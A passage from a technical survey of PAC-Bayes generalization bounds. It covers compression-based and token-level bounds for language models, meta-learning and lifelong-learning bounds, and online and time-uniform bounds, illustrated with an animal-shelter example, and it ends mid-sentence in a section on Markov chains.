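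The method seems well suited to a learner that receives data in sequence. Wu and colleagues suggest studying this case, where circumstances determine how the data are split, but their theorem assumes that every portion comes from the same distribution. If the distribution changed, R(π) would mean something different at each step and the terms could no longer be added together.

### Short descriptions as priors

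A prior can also favour hypotheses that are easy to describe. Fix a code that turns hypotheses into strings of bits, and give a hypothesis with a description of C bits a prior probability of roughly 2^(−C). This is a practical version of a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues have used it for networks since 2022. If the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, then

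KL ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C,

where the second term pays for marking where the description ends. The divergence is finite because the hypotheses form a countable list, so the bound covers a single, non-random network. Everything fixed before the data arrive costs nothing, including the architecture, the random seeds and any weights from earlier training on other data.

PAC-Bayes bounds divide description length by the number of examples, so the same description loosens the bound more when there are fewer examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers learning a prompt instead of weights. A prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a description length of about 216 nats under a uniform prior. With 100 examples, that alone makes the square-root bound vacuous, so the paper uses more informative priors.

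### Language models

What counts as an independent example is not obvious for a language model. Lotfi and colleagues first used whole documents, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). Modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than they have training documents, so a non-vacuous bound required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which severely degraded its performance.

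Lotfi and colleagues then derived a bound for single tokens. Successive tokens are not independent, so the bound keeps the context of each training token fixed and limits the expected loss when only that token is redrawn, averaged over the training contexts. It holds no matter how each token depends on earlier ones.

Finzi and colleagues tightened this result and applied it to Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Because this loss has no upper limit, they mix the model's predictions with a small uniform probability. They also round the weights to b bits each. For this smoothed and rounded model,

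expected loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + rounding loss.

Here V is the vocabulary size, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and c is the description length divided by the number of training tokens. For a model with one parameter per 20 training tokens, which is close to optimal for a fixed computing budget, c is about b ln 2 / 20. In the paper's example, with V = 50,000 and b = 3, the added terms total about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing evenly among about 45.

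In the experiments with 4 bits per weight, both Σ and the rounding loss fell as the models grew, so the bound improved with scale. Rounding failed on the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, so Finzi and colleagues left it out. The bound does not directly cover new documents, because its contexts come from the training set. They note that the step from training contexts to new documents still needs explaining.

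Bounds that count something other than weights have been looser so far. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features inside the model, which is around 10,000. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, barely below the 15.62 of random guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, and random guessing gives 17.97.

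A bound on the accuracy of whole answers is closer to what a user wants. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained one for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, after further training in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They assume that the prompts are i.i.d. but not that the tokens within an answer are, because the proof treats the answer as a function of the prompt, the model and independent random noise.

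They first train a "teacher" without any restriction on size. Then they train a "student" to imitate it while changing only 3,984 numbers, and round each of these to one of five levels. The theorem's complexity penalty depends only on the final student, however large the teacher was. The students' descriptions take 3,426 to 7,987 bits, all under a kilobyte, and the students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the original model's.

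The amount of data affects the penalty more than the subject does. The descriptions for mathematics and database queries are nearly the same length, but the mathematics bound uses 456,285 prompts and the database bound uses 2.5 million. By the paper's formula, the total penalty is about 11 points for mathematics and 6 for database queries.

The bound does not count the original model's complexity, which is valid only if that model is independent of the prompts used to compute the bound. The mathematics questions come from a public collection, and some may have been in the model's earlier training data. If so, the prior is not independent of the prompts.

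### The plain rival: a held-out test set

Anyone who can set aside labelled examples can get a guarantee without PAC-Bayes. If a fixed predictor makes k errors on m fresh examples, the upper limit on its risk is the largest p for which k or fewer errors would have probability at least δ. Bazinet and colleagues also trained an ordinary network, ResNet-18, which misclassified 5.84% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With δ = 0.01, this formula gives a limit of about 6.4%, while their PAC-Bayes approach gives 28.13% for the same network. Someone without a separate test set could hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. At a 6% held-out error rate, the limit would be only about 0.8 percentage points higher than that rate.

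The comparison is similar for the language model. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for prompts not used in training, which does not depend on description length. With 4,096 held-out prompts, 64 answers to each and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.4 points, less than a quarter of the penalty for mathematics. Holding out that many would use less than 1% of the prompts.

So for a large model with plenty of labelled data, the held-out test is the better certificate. A PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when labels are scarce and every example is needed for training, as was already the case for the shelter with its 20 thresholds. The bound can also serve as the training objective, because it holds for all posteriors at once, whereas a test set is no longer valid once a model has been trained on it. Comparing 1,000 finished models on one test set is still practical, since it only replaces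 ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), but there is no such simple correction for gradient descent on the test errors.

### From a random network to a single one

Hardly anyone deploys a randomised network. The compression bounds avoid the problem by covering a single network, but only a heavily compressed one. Bazinet and colleagues obtain a guarantee for an unmodified network f by comparing it with a surrogate h that has a good bound. The target f can only be wrong where h is wrong or where the two disagree, so

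R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

The learner can estimate the second term from unlabelled examples. Adding it roughly doubles the bounds, from 2.28% to 4.83% on MNIST and from 14.04% to 28.13% on CIFAR-10, because the worst case counts every disagreement as an error by f, even though f is more accurate than the surrogate here. The best surrogate was a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. It gave 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, so the held-out method gives the tightest bounds even in this comparison.

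The other route is to use the network at the mean of the posterior. Writing m for this network, the exact penalty that Lemire Paquin and colleagues calculate is

[R(m) − R(ρ)] − [r(m) − r(ρ)].

The first bracket is the effect on new data of removing the randomness, and the second is the effect on the training data. The penalty is small if the two effects match, even when each is large. For smooth losses and networks, they prove an upper bound on the penalty that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This bound also shrinks as the posterior narrows, but a narrower posterior raises the KL term.

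Earlier methods used a margin loss, which counts an answer as correct only if the right class wins by a set amount. Gradient descent can't train on such a loss directly, and in one of these methods part of the penalty remains no matter how much data there is. The smoothness approach removes both problems, but the comparison of bounds so far covers only linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. The experiments on CIFAR-10 test a training method suggested by the theory.

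### An easy problem that defeats the bound

Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved in 2020 that PAC-Bayes analysis can fail on a very easy task, learning a threshold on a line. For any algorithm that learns thresholds, there is a distribution without label noise for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large.

This can happen in the shelter example. Suppose the threshold can be any real number and every cat weighs slightly less than every dog. A posterior that makes no errors must lie in the gap between their weights. If the prior gives that gap probability s, the KL divergence is at least ln(1/s), which grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Yet the task needs no more data. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, and the textbook's VC formula gives a margin of 0.32 for 1,000 records and δ = 0.01, however narrow the gap.

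This problem limits what the theory can explain more than it limits the guarantees we can compute. A threshold stored in 64 bits has a KL term of at most 44 under a uniform prior, which gives a margin of 0.16 on the same records. Splitting the data also avoids the problem, since the shelter can learn a threshold on one half and test it on the other with a KL term of zero.

A third reply is to replace the KL divergence. Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use distances that measure how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the prior into the posterior. These stay finite when the posterior puts probability where the prior has none, and even when each distribution puts all its probability on a single predictor. One of these distances, total variation, is never more than 1. But the bounds also require that the gap between risk and empirical risk not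 change too sharply from one hypothesis to another. Beck and colleagues show that a small VC dimension is one way to satisfy this condition. This covers thresholds, but for deep networks it brings back the capacity measures that PAC-Bayes was meant to avoid.

### Whether a tight bound explains anything

The objection from Ebtekar and colleagues goes deeper because it applies even to tight bounds. Their example uses rules that assign one of 19 answers to each of 19 inputs. The learner has seen the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and in each case the answer was the same as the input. The rule "answer with the input" fits these data, but so does a cubic formula that gives 9 for the input 0. The first rule belongs to a family of 361 straight-line formulas, and the cubic belongs to another family of 361. A uniform prior on either family gives a complexity term of ln 361, about 5.9, so the bound does not favour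 either rule. In their view, networks generalise because of whatever makes the prior suit the world, and the bound takes this as given.

A certificate is valid whether or not anyone can justify the choice of prior. If the learner fixed its prior in advance, and the empirical risk and the divergence both turned out small, the risk is small with the stated confidence. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves list non-vacuous bounds among the positive signs that the theory of overfitting applies to real networks. But their criticism still applies when the bounds are used to explain why learning works, and Finzi and colleagues concede a similar point. They can infer from a model's training curve that the model contains little information, but they can't explain why.

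Despite their dispute, the two sides also favour similar priors. Ebtekar and colleagues want a prior that favours programs that are short given all the information the learner already has. The bound for Qwen3.5-4B has the same form, since it counts only the description length of the change to the original model.

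## Guarantees for future tasks drawn from the same source

The bound for Qwen3.5-4B benefits from what the original model had already learned, but computing it requires prompts from the new task. When new tasks keep arriving, it would be useful to have a guarantee for the next one before seeing any of its data. This is possible in Baxter's model, which assumes that all tasks are drawn independently from one task environment.

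Suppose a charity runs animal shelters across a country. Each shelter separates cats from dogs by weight, but the best threshold varies with the local mix of breeds. Each shelter is a task, and the charity wants to prepare for shelters it hasn't opened yet. Baxter's guarantees for this setting used Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2014) proved a PAC-Bayes bound, whose value also depends on the data and on the algorithm that learns each task.

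### Distributions over priors

Pentina and Lampert treat the prior as something to be learned. Before seeing any task, the learner fixes a hyperprior Π₀, a distribution over possible priors. After seeing n tasks, it chooses a hyperposterior Π, another distribution over priors, which gives more probability to those that worked well. For the charity, one candidate prior might spread its probability over thresholds from 4 to 6 kg, the next over 5 to 7 kg, and so on. The hyperprior could give every candidate the same probability, and the hyperposterior would then give more to the candidates that suit most of the existing shelters.

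When a new task arrives, the learner draws a prior π from Π, trains on the new task's data with a fixed algorithm, and predicts with the resulting posterior ρ. The transfer risk R(Π) is the expected loss of this procedure, averaged over the new task, its training sample, the prior, the hypothesis and the test example. The guarantee is therefore available before the new task's data arrive, but it applies to a predictor trained on those data. The empirical counterpart r(Π) is the average training error on the n observed tasks when the learner draws its prior from Π.

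### The bound and its two stages

Write KL_env for KL(Π‖Π₀), which measures how far the learner moved at the level of the environment. Write KL_task for the divergence between a task's posterior and its prior, averaged over the observed tasks and over priors drawn from Π. If each task has m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all hyperposteriors at once,

R(Π) ≤ r(Π) + (KL_env + ln(2/δ) + 1/8)/√n + (KL_task + (KL_env + ln(2/δ))/n + 1/8)/√m.

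If the tasks differ in size, m is the harmonic mean of their sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. When half the tasks have 10 examples and the other half have 1,990, the ordinary mean is 1,000 but the harmonic mean is about 20.

The proof uses an intermediate quantity, the true risk of each observed task's trained posterior on that task, averaged over the tasks. The first stage bounds the expected risk on a new task from the environment in terms of this average. It treats each task, together with its training sample, as a single example and each prior as a hypothesis. The "loss" of a prior on such an example is the true risk on that task of the posterior obtained by training from that prior on that sample. Because the tasks are drawn independently from one source, these n examples are i.i.d., and Catoni's linear form applies with the hyperprior as the prior and the hyperposterior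 as the posterior. Setting λ = √n and using half of δ gives the term that is divided by √n.

The second stage goes from the samples to the observed tasks. It pools all nm examples, and a hypothesis now consists of one prior and n predictors, one for each task. The examples come from n different distributions, but they are independent given the tasks, which is enough for Hoeffding's lemma. The divergence for the whole hypothesis is KL_env + n × KL_task. Setting λ = n√m and using the other half of δ gives the term divided by √m.

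The learner can compute every term, so the bound is a certificate if the tasks really are i.i.d. However, it needs the data from all n tasks. A change in the hyperposterior changes the posterior on every old task, so the learner has to retrain on the old data to find r(Π). A continual learner that has discarded those data can't do this. (The transfer risk also ignores any loss of skill on the old tasks themselves.)

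### What more tasks can and cannot do

For δ = 0.05, KL_env = 5 and KL_task = 20, the theorem adds the amounts in the table to the average training error.

| Tasks n | Examples per task m | Environment part | Task part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.881 | 0.639 | 1.52 (vacuous) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.636 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.881 | 0.064 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.15 |

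Increasing the number of tasks a hundredfold cuts the environment part by a factor of ten but hardly changes the task part. With 1,000 examples per task, the total stays above 0.63 however many tasks the learner sees. Reducing the task part to 0.1 would take about 40,000 examples per task.

The task part remains because r(Π) is a training error. Each posterior has adapted to its own sample, so its training error tends to understate its risk. Averaging over more tasks estimates the average training error more precisely but does not remove this understatement.

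Pentina and Lampert used the bound mainly as a training objective for linear predictors. One of their algorithms learns a typical weight vector around which the tasks vary, and another learns a small set of features that all tasks can share. They tested the algorithms on exam scores, treating each of 139 London schools as a task, and on radar data about land mines from 29 regions. Given enough observed tasks, the algorithms predicted better on held-out tasks than learning each task separately did, and about as well as existing hand-designed methods.

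### A tighter bound and an algorithm for neural networks

Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, kept the first stage but changed the second. They apply a bound of McAllester's type to each task separately and divide δ among the tasks. With KL_i for the divergence on task i, the result for tasks of equal size is

R(Π) ≤ r(Π) + √( (KL_env + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ) + the average over tasks of √( (KL_env + KL_i + ln(2nm/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

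If every KL_i is 20, the added terms for 1,000 examples per task are 0.40 with 100 tasks and 0.18 with 10,000 tasks, compared with 1.52 and 0.72 before. The task part still doesn't shrink with n, and rises slightly from 0.142 to 0.150 because δ has to cover more tasks.

Most of the improvement comes from the square roots. In the linear form, λ = √n is the best choice only when the divergence and the confidence term sum to 1/8, and here they sum to almost 9. If the 2014 proof used values of λ near the best ones (about 83 and 40,000 for 100 tasks, instead of 10 and 3,162), it would add only 0.31. The learner would have to fix these values in advance or accept a slightly looser bound in order to choose them from a list.

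Amit and Meir turned the bound into an algorithm called MLAP, which trains the shared prior and all the task posteriors together by gradient descent. They made tasks from the MNIST digits by shuffling the ten labels or by swapping 200 pairs of pixels. The learner trained on five label-shuffled tasks or ten pixel-swapped tasks, with 60,000 examples each, and then had to learn a new task from 2,000 examples.

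| Method | Test error, shuffled labels | Test error, swapped pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised network trained from scratch | 2.27% | 7.92% |
| MLAP with the bound above | 0.91% | 3.40% |
| MLAP with a bound of Seeger's type | 0.75% | 3.54% |
| Same algorithm with a Bayesian objective | 0.85% | 3.52% |
| Same algorithm with the 2014 bound | 82.8% | 74.9% |

The 2014 bound failed as an objective because its complexity terms far outweighed the training error. The learned priors suited the tasks. For shuffled labels, the prior kept the lower layers nearly fixed and let the output layer change, and for swapped pixels it did the opposite. With only one or two shuffled-label tasks to learn from, however, using the learned prior gave worse results than using none.

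These error rates are not guarantees. With five tasks and δ = 0.05, the environment part of Amit and Meir's bound is at least 0.81, even if the hyperposterior equals the hyperprior. With ten tasks it is at least 0.58. The theorem also assumes that the new task's sample size comes from the same source as the others, which was not true in these experiments. Since the Bayesian objective did about as well, the experiments are better evidence for learning a prior from several tasks than for this particular bound.

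Held-out data also do better here if the only goal is certification. The charity could learn its prior from half of its shelters. At each of the others, it would train on all but one record and test on the remaining one. Each test loss is an independent, unbiased estimate of the transfer risk for a new shelter with the same number of training records. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.17 for 100 shelters and 0.017 for 10,000, with no task part. The PAC-Bayes bound is still useful as a training objective.

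### Tasks that are not independent draws

Real tasks often depend on one another. In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) give the example of predicting the outcomes of chess games, where games that share a player are related. They replace the i.i.d. assumption in two ways.

In the first, all tasks still come from one fixed environment, but some depend on others. The learner must know which ones. It draws a graph that joins every pair of dependent tasks and then divides the tasks into groups with no joined pairs inside any group. (The theorem also allows a task to be shared fractionally between groups.) With k groups in a simple division, the environment part of the bound becomes

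√(k/n) × (KL_env + ln(2/δ) + ln k + 1/8).

Suppose the charity has 10,000 shelters, four in each town, and shelters in the same town share a population of strays. The shelters can be split into four groups, each with one shelter from every town, and the environment part rises from 0.088 to 0.204. If every task depends on every other, the number of groups k equals the number of tasks n, and this part no longer shrinks as tasks are added. The learner must choose the groups before it sees the data.

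In the second, the environment itself changes, and each new one may depend on everything that came before. A single prior for all tasks may then be useless, so the learner looks for a good transfer algorithm instead, one that takes the samples from the previous task and the current task and returns a posterior. The hyperprior and hyperposterior become distributions over such algorithms. What has to stay constant is how well each algorithm works. For every algorithm A and every step i, the expected risk of A on task i, given everything up to task i − 2, must equal the same number. The environment part is then

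(KL_env + ln(2/δ) + 1/2)/√(n − 1),

which is almost the same as in the i.i.d. case. Successive pairs of tasks overlap, so the proof handles the odd and even pairs separately, and this accounts for the larger constant.

Pentina and Lampert illustrate this with points in a plane whose distribution rotates by 30 degrees from each task to the next. Each candidate algorithm rotates the previous task's data by some angle and adds them to the current task's data. With 10 examples per task, the angle chosen by minimising the bound gave an average test error of 14.2%. Ignoring the previous task gave 15.0%, and using the correct rotation gave 13.5%, so the chosen angle provided about half of the possible benefit.

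The condition allows a lot of change as long as the change is regular. If small dogs become more popular at a steady pace, a rule such as "lower last year's threshold by 0.2 kg" may work equally well every year. If the trend ends, the rule fails, and no one can tell from earlier years' data when that will happen. Pentina and Lampert point out that without a condition of this kind, an algorithm could work on every observed task and fail on the next.

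### Learners that choose their own data

The charity's predictions don't affect which records it receives. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward for that action, so its data depend on its own choices. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) extends the two-stage argument to this case. The tasks are still i.i.d., but the data sets aren't, because the learner's actions in one task depend on earlier tasks.

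Closing this gap requires two further assumptions. The first is that, for any given prior, the expected reward is no lower on later tasks than on earlier ones. The second is that the particular data seen so far stops affecting the expected reward as the number of tasks grows. The second assumption removes a term that the learner can't easily compute, which Flynn and colleagues set to zero when they calculate their bounds.

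Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorems give lower bounds on the average reward, so a bound below 0 is vacuous. In the simplest test, two of the ten actions usually had an 80% chance of giving a reward, and the other eight had a 20% chance. After 100 tasks of 20 rounds each, the best version of the algorithm averaged about 0.80 per round. The highest bound, which came from a different setting of the algorithm, was 0.24, below the 0.32 expected from choosing actions at random. With 20 actions, all the bounds were below 0 unless the hyperprior already favoured the best action, and even then the best bound was 0.34, compared with 0.35 expected from random choice.

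Reinforcement learning adds states that change as the agent acts. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm called EPIC for an agent that meets a long stream of tasks. The agent maintains and updates a "world policy", a distribution over the parameters of its policy (the rule that selects its actions).

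1. It stores the next N tasks in memory, usually 10 or 25.
2. It draws policies from the current distribution and runs them on these tasks.
3. It adjusts the distribution to increase the average reward, with a penalty for moving away from a prior.
4. It moves the prior part of the way towards the learned distribution, clears the memory and starts again.

Unlike a learner that minimises the 2014 bound, the agent never has to go back to old data. Zhang and colleagues tested a version with Gaussian distributions, EPICG, on simulated robots and control problems, with 1,000 or 2,000 tasks in each series. The tasks differed in features such as gravity, the size of a robot's body parts or the direction it had to move. In most series, EPICG earned higher rewards than six alternatives, including an agent that learned every task from scratch. Without the penalty, rewards were lower and more variable.

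The accompanying theorem is much weaker than these results. It compares the observed reward with the expected reward over the K tasks the agent has already met, using the policy distribution in force at the time. It therefore doesn't bound the transfer risk. For tasks of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, one of the two terms in the gap is

2H√N / K^((1 − γ)/2),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that also sets the confidence level. With K = 2,000, N = 25 and γ = 1/4, this is 0.58H, more than half of the highest total reward possible.

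The other term is worse. It is proportional to 1/√s_min, where s_min is the smallest non-zero probability that any of the policy distributions assigns to any set of policies. EPICG, the version used in the experiments, has Gaussian policy distributions, which assign arbitrarily small probabilities to small enough sets, so s_min is zero and the bound is infinite. The proof also doesn't match the algorithm. Each time the algorithm updates its prior, it gives the learned distribution a weight of λ, but the proof uses 1 − λ. Because λ decays over time, the algorithm's prior moves less with each update, while the prior in the proof gets closer to the learned distribution. EPIC's performance is good evidence for the method, but the theorem adds no usable guarantee.

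### How far an average over tasks reaches

Even a tight bound on the transfer risk limits only the average error over tasks. Suppose the charity's average training error is 0.03 and Amit and Meir's bound adds 0.18, for a limit of 0.21. The average would still be within that limit if 42% of new shelters had an error rate of 50% and the rest had no errors, so a manager opening a particular shelter has no guarantee for it.

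Once the shelter has its own records, the manager can get a guarantee for it from the ordinary single-task bound, using a prior drawn from the hyperposterior. The bound holds whether or not the shelter came from the same environment as the others, but it will be loose if the learned prior doesn't suit the shelter.

Before those records exist, the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that future tasks come from the same source as the observed ones. The theorem covers rare kinds of task. If 1% of shelters take in only toy dogs, the charity has a 37% chance of seeing none of them among its first 100, but failing on every such shelter would add at most 0.01 to the transfer risk. The theorem doesn't cover kinds of task that have zero probability in the environment. If the charity starts taking in foxes, its bound for cat-and-dog shelters remains true but doesn't limit the error at fox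 shelters, however many shelters the charity has already observed. Guarantees for arbitrary sequences of tasks don't assume a common source, but they limit a different quantity.

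## Guarantees along a stream of data or tasks

Suppose a single shelter takes in animals one at a time for years. For each arrival, the learner predicts the species from the weight, a vet supplies the correct species, and the learner updates its posterior. Litters arrive together and the mix of animals changes over time, so the records are not i.i.d. A PAC-Bayes bound can hold for this stream without any assumption about how the animals arrive, but it limits only the average risk over the steps the learner has already completed.

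### Comparing each loss with its expectation given the past

Let ℓ(h, zᵢ) be the loss of hypothesis h on the i-th animal. The conditional risk Rᵢ(h) is the expected value of that loss given the first i − 1 animals. If the data are i.i.d., it equals the ordinary risk R(h) at every step. But if the last three animals were kittens from a box of six, the next one is almost certainly a kitten, and Rᵢ(h) is close to the loss of h on kittens.

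The difference Dᵢ = Rᵢ(h) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) has mean zero given the past. The running sum D₁ + … + Dₙ is therefore a martingale, which is a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A gambler's total winnings in a fair game are the standard example.

Catoni's proof used independence to turn the expectation of a product of n exponentials into a product of n expectations. With a martingale, we can deal with the factors one at a time, starting from the last. Given the first n − 1 examples, all the earlier factors are constants, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the expectation of the last factor to e^(λ²/8). Doing the same for example n − 1, then n − 2, and so on gives

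E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] ≤ e^(nλ²/8),

exactly as for i.i.d. data. (Here λ multiplies a sum of losses instead of an average, so it is n times smaller than the λ in the earlier formulas.) The change of measure and Markov's inequality then work as before.

The result is informative only if the stream is partly random. If the past completely determines the next example, the conditional risk equals the loss, so a bound on it only restates losses already observed.

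### A prior that moves with the stream

*Online PAC-Bayes Learning* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) lets both the prior and the posterior change at every step. The priors P₁, P₂, … form an "online predictive sequence". Pᵢ may depend only on the first i − 1 examples, so P₁ does not depend on any data. Each prior must also give probability zero to any set of hypotheses that had probability zero under the previous prior. The posterior from one step can serve as the prior for the next if the learner never restores probability to hypotheses it has ruled out.

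Let Qᵢ be the posterior for step i, and write Rᵢ(Qᵢ) and ℓ(Qᵢ, zᵢ) for averages over hypotheses drawn from it. For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ Rᵢ(Qᵢ) ≤ Σ [ ℓ(Qᵢ, zᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)/λ ] + λn/2 + ln(1/δ)/λ,

where both sums run over the n steps. The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of the data.

Haddouche and Guedj point out that, unlike the usual theorem, the bound holds for one sequence of posteriors and not for all sequences at once. The learner has to fix its procedure in advance or accept a looser bound for each alternative it tries. They also examine a workaround that applies Catoni's bound to each example separately and combines the results. This covers every sequence of posteriors, but with 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05 it adds at least 4.9 per step to a loss that never exceeds 1.

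### The training bound and the test bound

The theorem yields two different guarantees, depending on whether Qᵢ is the learner's posterior after or before it has seen example i.

If Qᵢ is the posterior after the update, ℓ(Qᵢ, zᵢ) is a training loss, because the learner has just adjusted to zᵢ. This gives the training bound. Its left-hand side is the updated predictor's expected loss on a fresh draw of the i-th animal, given the same past. A low value means the learner did not overfit to the particular animal that came in. It doesn't measure how well the learner will classify animal i + 1.

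The training bound also suggests an update rule. For each new example, the posterior that minimises ℓ(Q, zᵢ) + KL(Q‖Pᵢ)/λ is the Gibbs posterior computed from Pᵢ and that example alone. If each prior is the previous posterior, then after n steps the learner has the same Gibbs posterior as if it had processed all the data in one batch.

Suppose the learner gives equal weight to the 5 kg and 6 kg thresholds when a 5.5 kg cat arrives. The 5 kg rule misclassifies it. With λ = 0.0245, that rule's weight falls from 0.500 to 0.494, and the term KL/λ is 0.003. With λ = 1, the learner would adapt faster, with the weight falling to 0.27, but the term λn/2 would add 0.5 per step to the training bound.

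For the test bound, Qᵢ is the posterior before the update, so the learner commits to it before the i-th animal arrives. It then depends only on the past and can serve as its own prior. Every KL divergence is zero, and the theorem becomes

Σ Rᵢ(Qᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(Qᵢ, zᵢ) + λn/2 + ln(1/δ)/λ.

The best fixed value of λ is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), and the slack per step then equals λ. For 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0245. If the predictions the learner made before each update had an average loss of 0.08, its average conditional risk over those steps was at most 0.1045, with 95% confidence.

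When the prior and posterior coincide, the change of measure has no effect, so this result is just the ordinary concentration of a martingale around its mean, with nothing specific to PAC-Bayes. The λ in the test bound need not match the learner's update rate, so the slack is the same even for a learner that updates very aggressively. It is also the same for a neural network of any size, trained by any method, as long as someone records the network's loss on each example before training on it.

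Hoeffding's lemma also halves the slack, to 0.0122, because for losses between 0 and 1 it allows λn/8 where Haddouche and Guedj have λn/2. The same margin applies to a single rule chosen before the data arrive. The shelter can change its predictor 10,000 times without widening the margin, because each version makes its prediction for an animal it has not yet seen.

The bound can hold even when the losses are large. A learner that guesses at random, for example, has an average loss of about 0.5 and a valid certificate of 0.51. Haddouche and Guedj contrast the bound with regret bounds, which don't directly limit the expected loss on new draws. They compared several PAC-Bayes update rules with online gradient descent on two medical and two housing datasets. A Gibbs posterior with a Gaussian prior did better than gradient descent on all three datasets where they ran it, and one with a Laplace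 prior did worse each time. But they shuffled each dataset first, so these experiments did not test the methods on drifting or dependent data.

### Bounds that hold at every time at once

The guarantees so far apply to a number of steps fixed in advance. A shelter trying out a new classifier would rather watch the results and end the trial as soon as the computed limit falls below 10%. It would then tend to stop during a lucky streak, and the stated confidence would be wrong. For i.i.d. losses that vary at all, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that a margin shrinking as 1/√n will fail at some sample size with probability 1. A shelter that kept recomputing the fixed-time bound after every animal would therefore eventually get a false one.

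Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, solve this problem by replacing Markov's inequality. For a fixed hypothesis, define

Mₜ = e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₜ) − tλ²/8).

Hoeffding's lemma implies that Mₜ is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. Markov's inequality then shows that the probability of Mₜ reaching 1/δ at any single fixed time is at most δ. Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, gives the same bound on the probability that Mₜ ever reaches 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts with one euro, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 euros, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop.

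An average of such processes over a prior is again a supermartingale, provided that the prior does not depend on the data. After the change of measure, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every time t and every posterior ρ,

average conditional risk of ρ ≤ average loss of ρ + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λt),

where both averages run over the first t steps. If the learner sets λ for a particular time n, this is exactly Catoni's bound at that time. Its validity at all other times costs nothing.

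Unlike Haddouche and Guedj's theorem, this one covers all posteriors at once. But it evaluates a single posterior on every step so far, so a learner that has just changed its posterior needs the old data to compute the average loss. The prior must also stay fixed.

Recording losses before each update avoids both restrictions. Chugg and colleagues allow the loss function to change from step to step, as long as the past determines it. The current predictor's loss on the next animal meets this condition. Treating that loss as the only hypothesis removes the KL term, and the test bound then holds at every time. The table gives the margins for δ = 0.05.

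| Steps so far | Valid only at this one time | Valid at all times, λ set for 10,000 steps | Valid at all times, square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0673 | 0.0995 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 | 0.0349 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0067 | 0.0120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 | 0.0041 |

With a fixed λ, the margin never falls below λ/8, which here is 0.0061. The last column uses √((KL + ln(t/δ))/t), which Chugg and colleagues obtain by averaging over many values of λ. This margin is looser at first but shrinks to zero. Letting λ decrease over time would also work, but only if the conditional risk stays constant. When the risk changes, a varying λ produces an average that weights some steps more than others.

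The binary-KL form, which was the tightest for ordinary data, is harder to make time-uniform. Its time-uniform version relies on a different argument that runs backwards in time. This version requires i.i.d. data and a fixed loss function, and it adds a small term that grows with log log t.

### Dependent data from a stable process

A bound on conditional risk doesn't show how well a predictor will do in the long run. To bound long-run risk, one can assume that the data, though dependent, come from a process whose rules don't change. In *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, Karagulyan and Alquier (2026) assume that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain and that each label depends only on its own input. In this kind of chain, the next input depends on the past only through the current input, the transition probabilities stay the same, and each input on its own has the same distribution.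 The risk is then the expected loss under this stationary distribution, which is the same for future inputs as for past ones.

Neighbouring records in a chain partly repeat each other, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. A quantity called the pseudo-spectral gap, γ, measures how fast the chain forgets its current state. It is 1 for independent inputs and approaches 0 for a chain that hardly ever changes. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed λ below n/10, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors,

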